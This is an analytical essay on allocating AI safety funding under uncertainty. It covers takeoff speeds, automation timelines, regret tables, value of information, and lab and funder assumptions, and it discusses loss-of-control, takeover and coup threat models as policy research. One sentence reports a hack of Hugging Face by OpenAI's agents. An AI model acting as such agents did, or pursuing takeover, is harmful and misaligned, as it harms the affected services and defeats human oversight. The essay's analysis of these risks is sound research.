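*Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014) compares a fast "takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it within days or months, with a slow one that takes years or decades. In a slow takeoff, the danger would become obvious to most people, and society might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Researchers would also know much more about the kind of system they were dealing with. Early work therefore matters more if takeoff is fast.

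For example, if a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.2 and a slow one 0.8, people might do 10 units of safety work in the fast case and 1,000 in the slow one. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit aimed at the fast case is then worth 0.2/10 = 0.02, while one aimed at the slow case is worth 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008. The extra unit does 25 times as much good when aimed at the fast case, even though that case is a quarter as likely.

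Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited this advice to technical research. Someone choosing a broader strategy shouldn't assume a fast takeoff, because the strategy can affect whether one happens. Their example was AI modelled on the brain, which would be hard to understand and so especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But the same opacity might make it harder for the AI to improve itself, and so make a fast takeoff less likely. They also worried that publicity about self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

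In 2017 a reader asked whether the argument depends on how hard the safety problem is. It does, since an eleventh unit of work achieves nothing if the problem needs 1,000 and a fast takeoff leaves time for only 10. Someone replied that the adjustment for difficulty should be modest, because nobody has robust evidence about it and a broad range is therefore plausible. If the problem is equally likely to need any order of magnitude of work, going from 10 units to 20 is as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Returns are then logarithmic again, so this kind of uncertainty supports the original argument.

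*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that in a fast takeoff, the risk never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people who worry about existential risk will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker systems that don't threaten humanity. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like one of these early problems. A company that wants to sell agents has its own reasons to prevent another such attack, so a philanthropic fund may do more good by working on failures that won't appear in weaker systems.

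### Are short timelines really better to work on?

A similar argument favours working on futures in which transformative AI arrives soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, tests this argument on three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the earliest scenario, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI takeover is higher, which are both reasons to focus on that scenario. But the later scenarios give the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money for this work, more time to grow. According to the note, the community has grown by 10–25% a year. Growth at those rates from 2027 to 2035 would multiply its resources by between two and six.

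Forethought adds a factor that people usually forget. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so:

value of work against takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two contributors estimated the second factor by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures to work out or act on those values. For 2027, one contributor estimated 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

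| AI research fully automated by the end of | First contributor | Second contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The contributors' estimates for 2027 differ about fivefold, mainly because the second contributor is much more pessimistic about people's values. But a factor that is the same for every date cancels when dates are compared, as *p* does between A and C. The first contributor thinks the future is worth 1.3 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and the second thinks 1.5 times. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is, so a funder has to multiply by those probabilities separately.

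Experienced researchers who can start at once may well pass that test, according to Forethought. Funders are less likely to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2027, so Forethought suggests they focus on dates nearer 2035. It warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 scenario look best. The distinction between people and money is probably the most useful part, because a research group and the foundation that supports it could agree on every probability and still sensibly plan for different dates.

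Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045 in work on making a future without AI takeover go better, which includes preventing AI-enabled coups, because takeover is less likely with a later date and the improvements are therefore more likely to count. This recommendation looks doubtful for Project C. The first contributor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries in the 2027 scenario and a 35% chance in the 2045 one. If it does, the estimated risk of a coup there is 22% in the 2027 scenario and 7% in the 2045 one. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 19% for 2027 and 2% for 2045.

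The contributor's estimate of the overall risk of concentrated power hardly changes between the two dates, but by 2045 most of the risk comes from China. A fund whose grantees work on American institutions therefore has far more risk to prevent in the 2027 scenario. It would have more to prevent in the 2045 scenario only if avoiding an AI takeover were more than about eight times as likely there as in the 2027 scenario. That is impossible for anyone who thinks the chance of avoiding a takeover in the 2027 scenario is above one in eight.

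### General arguments and narrow programmes

Many people come to AI work through what Clarke calls a general argument, which supports only the broad premise. One such argument is that transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century and that, if it does, influencing it is among the best ways to improve the long-run future. A specific argument adds a risk model.

Clarke concludes that funders should support a broader range of AI work if the best arguments are general than if they single out one kind of danger. Clarke also complains that critics sometimes cite disagreement about risk scenarios as an objection to all AI work, when it counts only against specific arguments.

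A general argument about transformative AI raises *p*, the probability of the broad premise that risk models A and C share. Since *p* cancels when the two models are compared, the argument can't justify either concentrating on A or splitting effort evenly. An even split requires roughly equal conditional credences and payoffs for the two models, which a funder has to defend separately.

One commenter replied that general arguments are more likely to be correct but give little guidance on how to solve the problem. For example, knowing that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth suggests emitting less, removing the gases from the air or cooling the planet some other way, while knowing only that human activity has upset the climate suggests no remedy. The commenter accepted that a general argument can still motivate someone to look for a specific one. Another commenter doubted that anyone can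 yet make highly specific arguments with much confidence, since even Clarke's example of one left many details unspecified.

Clarke suggested using general arguments to explain why people should care, and specific ones to decide what they should do. The first commenter answered with a story in which Alice, a safety researcher, persuades Bob that AI will have an enormous effect on the world. Bob starts worrying about racial discrimination and military AI, but Alice tells him to work on training AI from human feedback, and he does. He ends up working on a different problem from the one he was given reason to care about, when perhaps he should be campaigning against military AI. Clarke agreed that people convinced by a specific argument should work on the problem it describes.

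A fund can treat its donors as Alice treated Bob. If it raises money by arguing that AI will change everything and then spends it all on Project A, its donors are relying on a credence it never showed them. If the fund published its conditional credences, donors who think C's model is more likely could give elsewhere.

### Using a survey to set the split

A funder without firm views could take its conditional credences from a survey. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, researchers gave each of the five named scenarios an average probability of between 15% and 18%, and gave "something else" 25%. With equal payoffs and logarithmic returns, the funder would divide its budget in those proportions. Individual researchers' answers were much less even, so this split would reflect a view that few of them held.

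Maxime Riche, who used the survey to rank research fields, defended the exercise against Clarke's doubts. Riche argued that the respondents' uncertainty is a good reason to diversify, and would justify discarding the results only if more reliable information existed. Riche also thought the wrong-goal scenarios overlapped fairly little with those about war or misuse, but accepted that the method needed a better account of which fields reduce which risks. Clarke objected more broadly that comparing whole fields makes little sense, and that people should compare specific plans. Riche replied that comparing fields takes much less work.

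Riche mainly wanted to know whether the main fields differ in importance by less than a factor of ten. If they do, a rough survey may be good enough, because spending on them can differ by more than that. In the fund's example, the credences in A and C differ by a factor of 3 and other people's spending by a factor of 30, and the difference in spending determined the grants. But Clarke is right that the funder still has to find a good plan, which a ranking of fields can't provide.

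### What laboratories and funders assume

Some organisations that do or fund this research have published their assumptions, though rarely with probabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It lists five assumptions and what each implies.

| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
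|---|---|
| Companies will keep building AI in the current way, by scaling up computing power and data | A focus on methods that fit existing training |
| AI can surpass the most capable people | Using AI to help people supervise AI |
| Arrival dates are very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | "Anytime" methods that the company could apply at short notice |
| AI may greatly speed up AI research | Giving AI more of the safety research too |
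| Capabilities won't jump suddenly without a jump in computing power or research effort | Testing methods as AI improves, and leaving the most extreme capabilities for later |

Shah and colleagues' plan covers misuse and misalignment. It leaves out AI mistakes, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to make much less likely to cause severe harm. It also leaves out "structural" risks, which come from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, because an AI developer has little power over them. That second choice reflects what a company can do, so a foundation shouldn't copy it. A foundation's money might do the most good on these neglected structural risks.

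The definition of misuse would also leave out a coup by the people who run the AI company, because it covers only users who make an AI cause harm against its developer's wishes. Such a coup is one of the most obvious ways Project C's risk model could come true.

Shah and colleagues also consider what happens if their first assumption is false. If progress from the current way of building AI stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a different kind of AI replaced it, the dangers would remain and the researchers would have to rethink their plan from the beginning. In the fund's terms, a stall lowers *p*, while a replacement could leave *p* unchanged and make Project A's methods useless. A fund that tracks only arrival dates could miss the second problem. Shah and colleagues recommend some research that takes longer to produce results,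 such as the mathematical theory of agents, alongside a developer's main plan.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, such systems cannot be made safe, so nobody should build them. Anthropic called its research a portfolio, aimed mainly at the intermediate scenario because research was most likely to change the outcome there. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of the danger and warn others.

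In the pessimistic scenario, some of this work could cause harm rather than just fail, especially training the most capable models in order to study them. Anthropic admitted that such research could speed up a dangerous technology. The word "portfolio" can obscure this risk. A project that does 10 units of good with probability 0.8 and 50 units of harm with probability 0.2 has an expected value of −2, even though it helps in most cases. The fund's table has no negative entries, so a fund considering such a project would have to add them.

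The statement is now partly out of date. In 2023 Anthropic described a period in which it had held Claude back, and it saw only the beginnings of AI speeding up AI research. By 2026, by the estimate that Lifland and colleagues used, AI had helped to roughly double the company's pace. A company in that position has much more influence over how fast AI improves, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord's warning against treating the scenario as fixed when choosing a strategy applies to it.

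Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, its 2025 call for technical safety research, began from the modest premise that transformative AI is plausible enough to plan for now, but focused on one danger, misaligned systems. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists 21 research areas, marking some as favourites and warning of a high bar for others. The call therefore covered many methods for addressing that danger, which hedges the skill assumption. Open Philanthropy wanted to find safety techniques for AI agents near human level, and techniques that could still work for superintelligence. These aims concern different stages of AI development, so news about its pace could change the balance between them.

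Dickens deliberately makes much stronger assumptions, arguing that recommendations everyone can accept tend to be weak. He assumes that misaligned AI could cause human extinction, that animal welfare matters and that funders should compare projects by cost-effectiveness. He sets aside AI-enabled coups, partly because he sees no path to solving that problem before transformative AI arrives. That reason concerns whether work on coups would help, so it isn't evidence that they are unlikely.

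The four recommended projects are talking to policymakers about extinction risk, drafting legislation to reduce it, persuading companies to train AI to treat animals better, and planning for animal welfare after transformative AI. Someone who cares only about people can drop the last two and keep the others.

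## Choosing projects that hold up if the risk model is wrong

The 3-to-1 split between Projects A and C depends on the fund's conditional credences in the two risk models, and a sceptical trustee could ask where those numbers came from. If nobody has a good answer, the fund can instead work out how each way of spending the money would turn out under every risk model it takes seriously, and choose one that never turns out too badly.

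**Robust decision making** is a systematic version of this. Planners use it under "deep uncertainty", where, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), nobody can assign a particular probability distribution to the rival models or scenarios. They list their options and a wide range of scenarios, and work out how each option does in each scenario. Then they look for scenarios in which a promising option fails, try to fix it, and test it again. They don't have to agree on how likely each scenario is. A **robust project** does acceptably well under many assumptions, even if it is the best choice under none of them.

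### The regret table

**Regret** is the gap between what a choice achieves in a given state of the world and what the best choice for that state would have achieved. If A's risk model is right, Project A achieves a value of 100 and Project B achieves 10, so a fund that put everything into B has a regret of 90. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

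The table below assumes that the fund spends its whole budget and that returns are linear, so half the money earns half the payoff.

| How the fund spends its money | Premise false | A's model right | C's model right | Neither model right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| All on B | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| All on C | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Half on A, half on C | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
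| Half on B, a quarter each on A and C | 5 | 70 | 70 | 5 | 70 |

The rule splits the budget equally between A and C. Project B is useful in every state, but a fund that chose it would miss 90 units of good in either high-stakes state. By this measure, two narrow bets that cover different dangers are more robust than one generic project. Each 10% of the budget moved from A and C to B adds 4 to the largest regret.

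The winning split achieves nothing in two of the four states, but its regret there is only 10 because no project could have achieved more than 10. Someone who wants a guarantee of some good in every state is using a different rule, "maximin", which picks the option with the highest minimum payoff. Maximin would put everything on B. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, though they agree only in special cases. A fund could also compromise by requiring at least 5 units in every state, which leads to the last row of the table.

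Maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome, is a poor rule for research because almost any project might fail. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026) models a company headquarters that doesn't know how productive a proposed project will be. If it judged projects by their worst possible profit, it would never invest. Under a regret rule, declining a project is a good decision if the project is useless and a serious mistake if it is excellent.

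### Preparing for AI crises without ranking them

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that this will work badly for AI. Its example is pandemic influenza, which headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations for it didn't account for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms, or without ever having any, as happened with COVID-19.

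One team started from what a government would need to be able to do. They considered four kinds of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each, they chose three yes-or-no questions in advance and looked for published scenarios to fit every combination of answers. For concentration of power, the questions were whether someone intends the outcome, whether they have the authority to use AI in that way, and whether a human approves the decisive action. The team wanted varied scenarios rather than likely ones, and when several fitted the same combination, they preferred the more severe.

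The team also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters judged whether the government would need the capability, could improvise it in time, or could use something else instead. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects. So far they have rated only 13 of the 65, with at most two ratings each, so the results mainly illustrate the method.

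Mengesha and colleagues applied five decision rules to these ratings. Under their "no-regret" rule, a capability qualifies if it is at least partly effective and its side effects aren't severe. Mobilising institutions and joint international action both ranked near the top under this rule and most of the others. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the outcome of the crisis. Under that rule, cutting off deployed AI ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

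A project can be "no-regret" in this sense and still have a large regret. Project B would pass the test in every state of the fund's table, yet its largest regret is 90. Coordination may be similar, helping a little in almost every case but rarely determining the outcome. That breadth is a good reason to do it when it is cheap, but a weaker reason to spend a large budget on it. The team describes one form of coordination, choosing a lead agency in advance for each kind of crisis, as roughly budget-neutral.

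The pilot also casts doubt on the assumption of linear returns. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the lack of any one of them would make the whole response fail. If A and C achieved nothing with less than the full $10 million, the largest regret from splitting the money between them would be 100, and funding B alone would be the best choice.

### Investments for any arrival date

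Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, apply similar reasoning to the date of AGI, which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, under the researchers' direction.) In response to the common argument that preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early, they accept that late preparation could be disastrous, but point out that early preparation also has downsides, such as rules that burden small companies and research that never happens. These downsides are easy to overlook because nobody can count them.

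One recommendation is to make investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different kind of AI. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. For research funders, they include better forecasting methods and better measures of what AI can do. By contrast, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if AGI is further off.

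Sarma and colleagues don't score these investments against scenarios, so the claim that they are robust is a judgement. They also admit that many of the recommended preparations won't be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some leaders of AI companies expect. A programme that needs five years to train evaluators would be of little use if AGI arrives in two. They recommend starting immediately and favouring whatever can be done quickly. A funder can apply this advice by asking when each supposedly robust project would first be useful.

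### Sharing out computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates regret explicitly. The model covers one AI company over the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts. Without regulation, the company uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% to research safety and 45% to serve customers. The probability of losing control of AI is then 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

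A regulator has to fix the three shares in advance, without knowing how well safety research works. The regulator can't reduce customers' service by more than a set amount or delay any advance by more than 12 months. Gan lists 13 ways safety research might work and, for each one, finds the best fixed shares for a regulator that knew it was true. Regret is how many percentage points higher the probability of catastrophe is under the shares the regulator chose than under those best shares.

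In one version of the model, the minimax-regret rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. These are four of the 13 results:

| Assumption about safety research | Catastrophe without regulation | Catastrophe with the chosen shares | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Also makes AI more capable | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
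| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |

Across all versions of the model and limits on lost service, the largest regret was between 4.8 and 8.4 points. In the ten possibilities where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, it never exceeded 0.28. Nearly the same shares are best in each of these cases, so the regulator doesn't need to know how productive safety research is. It would gain much more from learning whether safety research speeds up capabilities, since that changes how much safety research it can allow.

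The last row shows that an option can have no regret and still be terrible. When every available option leads to near-certain catastrophe, choosing the best one helps little, so a funder should look for new options rather than a better way to choose among the existing ones.

Gan also warns that the results depend on the scale used to measure regret. If better shares would make survival 2.67 times as likely, they would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to 33%, a regret of 42 points, but a 99.25% probability only to 98%, a regret of 1.25 points. Measuring regret in percentage points therefore gives little weight to the most dangerous possibilities. The model also assumes the formula for danger and a company that always obeys, and it represents rivals only as a deadline.

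In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses much the same scenario but looks for guarantees instead of low regret. The aim is to find when a regulator can guarantee both a cap on the danger in any month and a delay of at most 12 months. No rule can guarantee both unless the productivity of safety research is at least 0.57 times the value Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. At 0.69 times that value, a company can meet both limits by spending a year on safety research before it resumes development. The probability of catastrophe is then 8%, and customers lose 13% of five years' services.

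If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is almost useless, it can't guarantee anything. So even a worst-case rule depends on someone's judgement about which possibilities are too unlikely to consider.

The companion paper also tests simple policies on ten versions of safety research. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lower the probability of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of a monthly cap on danger ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. But a policy that helps in all ten versions can still fail in a case outside them. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the probability by 5.4 points, because slower development means more time with dangerous systems.

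### Work that both camps support

A fund unsure of the broad premise might look for projects that people who reject it would also support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will probably resemble those of earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread gradually. They refuse to base policy on probabilities of catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model for calculating such probabilities. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong.

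They favour resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong, and think three kinds of resilience work will help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building knowledge and capacity, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
- practical defences, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

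"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that some other resilience policies could backfire. Releasing AI models openly and encouraging competition would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting who can build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power in a few companies.

Suppose a project to promote open models has a value of 30 if the broad premise is false and −50 if A's risk model is right. A fund that put everything into it would have a regret of 150 in the second case, far above any figure in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue such policies cautiously, while preparing to change course. That seems hard to justify unless they judge the second case fairly unlikely, and they distrust estimates of that kind.

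In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with several contributors to *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Both groups agree that alignment is unsolved and that research on it deserves investment. They also support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. None of them would let current AI control critical systems, and all think that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

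This is good evidence that some work is worthwhile on both views, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. *AI 2027* treats alignment as extremely important for the most capable systems, on the expectation that other ways of controlling them will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor call it helpful, but expect other controls to provide much of the protection. Two trustees who give the broad premise credences of 0.05 and 0.9 could both sign a statement that Project A is worthwhile and still want very different budgets for it.

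Some views also fall outside the two camps. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but argues that their policy conclusions may be right for almost the opposite reason, that AI is so unusual that defenders must not fall behind attackers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned that even alignment research could do harm if the real danger is human misuse.

### Objections to choosing by regret

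One objection to generic work is that it is weak everywhere. The regret table supports this objection, but only for the payoffs in the example. With two dangers to cover, funding B would make sense only if its payoff were above 50 in every state. With projects for eleven equally serious dangers, splitting the money evenly among them would have a largest regret of about 91, and putting it all into B would lower that to 90. Generic work is therefore most attractive when there are too many dangers to cover separately.

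That example also shows how much the result depends on the list of scenarios. Suppose the fund divided C's risk model into coups by governments and coups by companies, each with its own project and a payoff of 100. The rule would give a third of the money to each of the three narrow projects, so work on coups would rise from half the budget to two-thirds without any new evidence about coups. An expected-value calculation is less prone to this because the original credence of 0.1 would be split between the two kinds of coup.

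Choosing in advance the questions that generate the scenarios, as Mengesha and colleagues did, makes this kind of manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out. They point out that when nobody assigns weights, the mix of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues' own scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress, which matters to a funder who doubts the broad premise.

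People also disagree about which scenarios belong on the list. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor treating some risks as "speculative" and giving them low priority. A funder that leaves out scenarios because they seem speculative is in effect assigning them a probability of zero.

The most serious objection is that the rule ignores what the fund knows. Minimax regret recommends spending half on A and half on C even if the credence in the broad premise is 0.05. At that credence, the split has an expected value of 1 unit, compared with 10 for B. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) offers a partial defence. In its model, a decision-maker doesn't know how reliable a signal is, and compares their belief with the one they would have held if they had known. Ignoring a signal that might be very informative then causes large regret, so the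 rule encourages people to use evidence. But this doesn't help a fund that leaves a well-supported credence out of its calculation.

A better approach is to use probabilities where one trusts them and the regret rule elsewhere. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It averages over uncertain quantities within each climate-economy model, then compares regrets across the models, because there is no strong consensus on how likely each model is to be right.

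If the fund trusts its credence of 0.4 in the broad premise but has no idea which risk model is right, Project A is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 if its model is right, and C is worth the same if its own model is right. The largest possible regret is 20 if the fund splits its money between A and C, and 30 if it gives everything to B. Splitting is the best choice as long as the credence is above 0.2. Below that, the fund should give everything to B.

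In the reverse case, a fund trusts its conditional credences of 0.3 and 0.1 but can't put a number on the broad premise. If the premise is true, A is worth 30 and both B and C are worth 10. If it is false, only B is worth anything. The best split is two-thirds on A and one-third on B, with a largest regret of about 7. Project C gets nothing, because B does as well when the premise is true and better when it is false.

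| What the fund can't put a number on | Project A | Project B | Project C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk model is right (*p* = 0.4) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 20 |
| The broad premise | 67% | 33% | 0% | 7 |
| Either of them | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 |

A fund that doubts the risk model should therefore hedge with a second narrow project, while one that doubts the broad premise should hedge with a generic project. Splitting the budget among all three projects because everything is uncertain would be a mistake in every row of the table.

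None of these answers should be kept for long. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) tests a minimax-regret policy for an investor who doesn't know an asset's average return. The policy treats that return as fixed, so it relies too heavily on early trends and fails to adapt when they change. Forecasts of AI have changed several times since 2024, and a fund that calculated regret once and followed the result for five years could fail in the same way.

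## Choosing what to find out first and when to change course

Forecasts of AI will keep changing, so a fund has good reason to spend some money learning more before it commits the rest. It can't investigate everything, and the assumption it doubts most isn't always the best one to investigate first. The **value of information** is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. It is zero if no answer would change the choice, even if an answer would greatly change what people believe.

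### What an answer is worth

Suppose the $10 million fund will put all its money into one project and returns are linear. Project A is then worth 30*p* on average, Project B 10 and Project C 10*p*. With no further information, the fund should choose A if *p* is above one third and B if it is below.

Suppose the fund could learn for certain whether the broad premise is true. It would choose A if the premise is true, which yields an average of 30 units, and B if it is false, which yields 10. When *p* is 0.4, the fund can expect 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 units. Without the answer, it would have chosen A and expected 12, so the answer is worth 6 units.

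The fund could instead learn which risk model is right, meaning which danger transformative AI would bring if it came. If this tells the fund nothing about whether the premise is true, *p* stays at 0.4 and a project aimed at the right danger is worth 40. The fund has a 0.4 chance of learning that A's or C's model is right, and a 0.6 chance of learning that neither is, in which case it chooses B, which is worth 10. The expected value is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22, which is 10 more than the fund could expect without the answer.

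| Credence in the broad premise (*p*) | Best choice without more information | Value of settling the premise | Value of settling the risk model | Value of settling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B, worth 10 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | A, worth 12 | 6 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 0.8 | A, worth 24 | 2 | 14 | 14.8 |

When *p* is 0.1, even a project aimed at the right danger is worth only 10, the same as B, so learning which danger is right is useless unless the fund also learns that the premise is true. A sceptical fund should therefore investigate the premise first. Learning whether the premise is true and learning which danger is right are equally valuable when *p* is 0.2. Above that, the fund should investigate the danger first if the costs are equal, and the value of settling the premise falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. A funder that has become much more confident in the broad premise, as Coefficient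 Giving's chief executive has, should be shifting its investigations from when transformative AI will arrive to how it could cause harm.

The priority is different for someone who is surer of the risk model than of the premise, because settling the premise is then worth more. Of the two earlier funders, the first had a credence of 0.2 in the premise and 0.9 in A's risk model, and the second had the reverse. If they can choose only between A and B, both value A at 18 and would pick it. Settling the premise is worth 8 to the first funder and 1 to the second, while settling the risk model is worth 1 to the first and 8 to the second.

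These figures also limit what the fund should pay for an investigation. If the money comes out of the same $10 million, at a *p* of 0.4 the fund could spend up to a third of its budget on settling the premise, because two-thirds of 18 is 12. It could spend up to 45% on settling the risk model. No study will settle either question completely, so the sensible limit is much lower.

Partial answers can be worth little. In an earlier example, a funder gave the broad premise a credence of 0.6 and expected a year's news to move it to 0.3 or 0.9. Although that is a large shift, Project B beats A by only one unit at 0.3, 10 to 9, so having the news before choosing is worth just 0.5 units. The same funder expected its conditional credence in A's model to move from 0.3 to 0.28 or 0.32. That news is worth nothing, because A remains the best choice in both cases.

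### Which check to make first

Sometimes a funder only wants to know whether one project should go ahead. If the project needs several assumptions to be true, the funder can reject it as soon as one proves false, without paying for the remaining checks. The cheapest order starts with the assumption that has the highest chance of being false relative to the cost of checking it.

For example, the broad premise might have a 0.5 chance of failing and take 100 units of effort to check, while the mechanism has a 0.3 chance of failing and takes 10. Checking the mechanism first takes 10 units, plus 100 in the 0.7 of cases where the mechanism holds, for an average of 80. Checking the premise first takes an average of 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 105. The mechanism should come first, even though the premise is more likely to fail. The premise should come first only if checking it took less than about 17 units.

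To see why the rule works, let check 1 have cost *c*₁ and chance of failure *f*₁, and likewise for check 2. Doing check 1 first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*c*₂ on average, and doing check 2 first costs *c*₂ + (1 − *f*₂)*c*₁. Subtracting one from the other shows that check 1 should go first when:

*f*₁/*c*₁ > *f*₂/*c*₂

With more than two checks, any other order can be improved by swapping two neighbours, as long as the failures are independent.

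In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt gives similar advice to researchers planning their own projects. Steinhardt used to start with the easy parts, then reach a hard part that ruined the whole plan. But starting with the hardest part isn't always right either. In one of the essay's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the first task fails, there is no need to do the second. Doing the easy task first therefore saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, and doing the hard one first saves 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the easy task should go first.

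That calculation applies when a failure shows only at the end of a task. For cases where it can show at any moment, Steinhardt ranks tasks by −ln(chance of success) divided by the time they take. The easy task then scores 0.0035 per minute and the hard one 0.0038, so the hard one should narrowly go first. An investigation that a funder can abandon halfway should therefore come somewhat earlier than one that gives results only at the end. In the fund's example, the mechanism comes first under both methods.

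Steinhardt thinks the larger gain comes from finding a quick way to test each part before completing any of them. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some before building the rest. The fund might do the same with its expensive premise. Suppose a quick review costs 5 and has a 0.3 chance of exposing a fatal problem, out of the total 0.5. Doing the review, the mechanism check and the full study in that order costs an average of 5 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.49 × 100 = 61, down from 80. Steinhardt admits such numbers are made up in practice, and the evidence that the approach works is mostly one researcher's experience of finishing more projects.

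The best order also depends on how many projects share an assumption. Suppose a large funder is considering ten projects that share a premise but have different mechanisms, with the same costs and chances as before. Checking the premise first costs an average of 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. Checking all ten mechanisms first costs about 200, because at least one will almost certainly survive and the premise will then need checking too. A research group with a single project should therefore often start with its mechanism, while its funder may do better starting with the premise.

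The rule includes only the cost of checking and leaves out what the fund would do if a check failed, so it can't replace the calculation of value. If the fund finds that A's model is wrong, it might switch to B or C, and what it gains depends on how good those are.

### Paying people to change a funder's mind

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the most ambitious attempt to buy information of this kind. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's assumptions about AI. They thought it quite possible that AI was a distraction, that it deserved even more attention, or that they were working on the wrong aspects of it. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and said that learning which would change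 how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

The largest prizes were for changing three credences, which were Beckstead's own:

| Claim | Beckstead's credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
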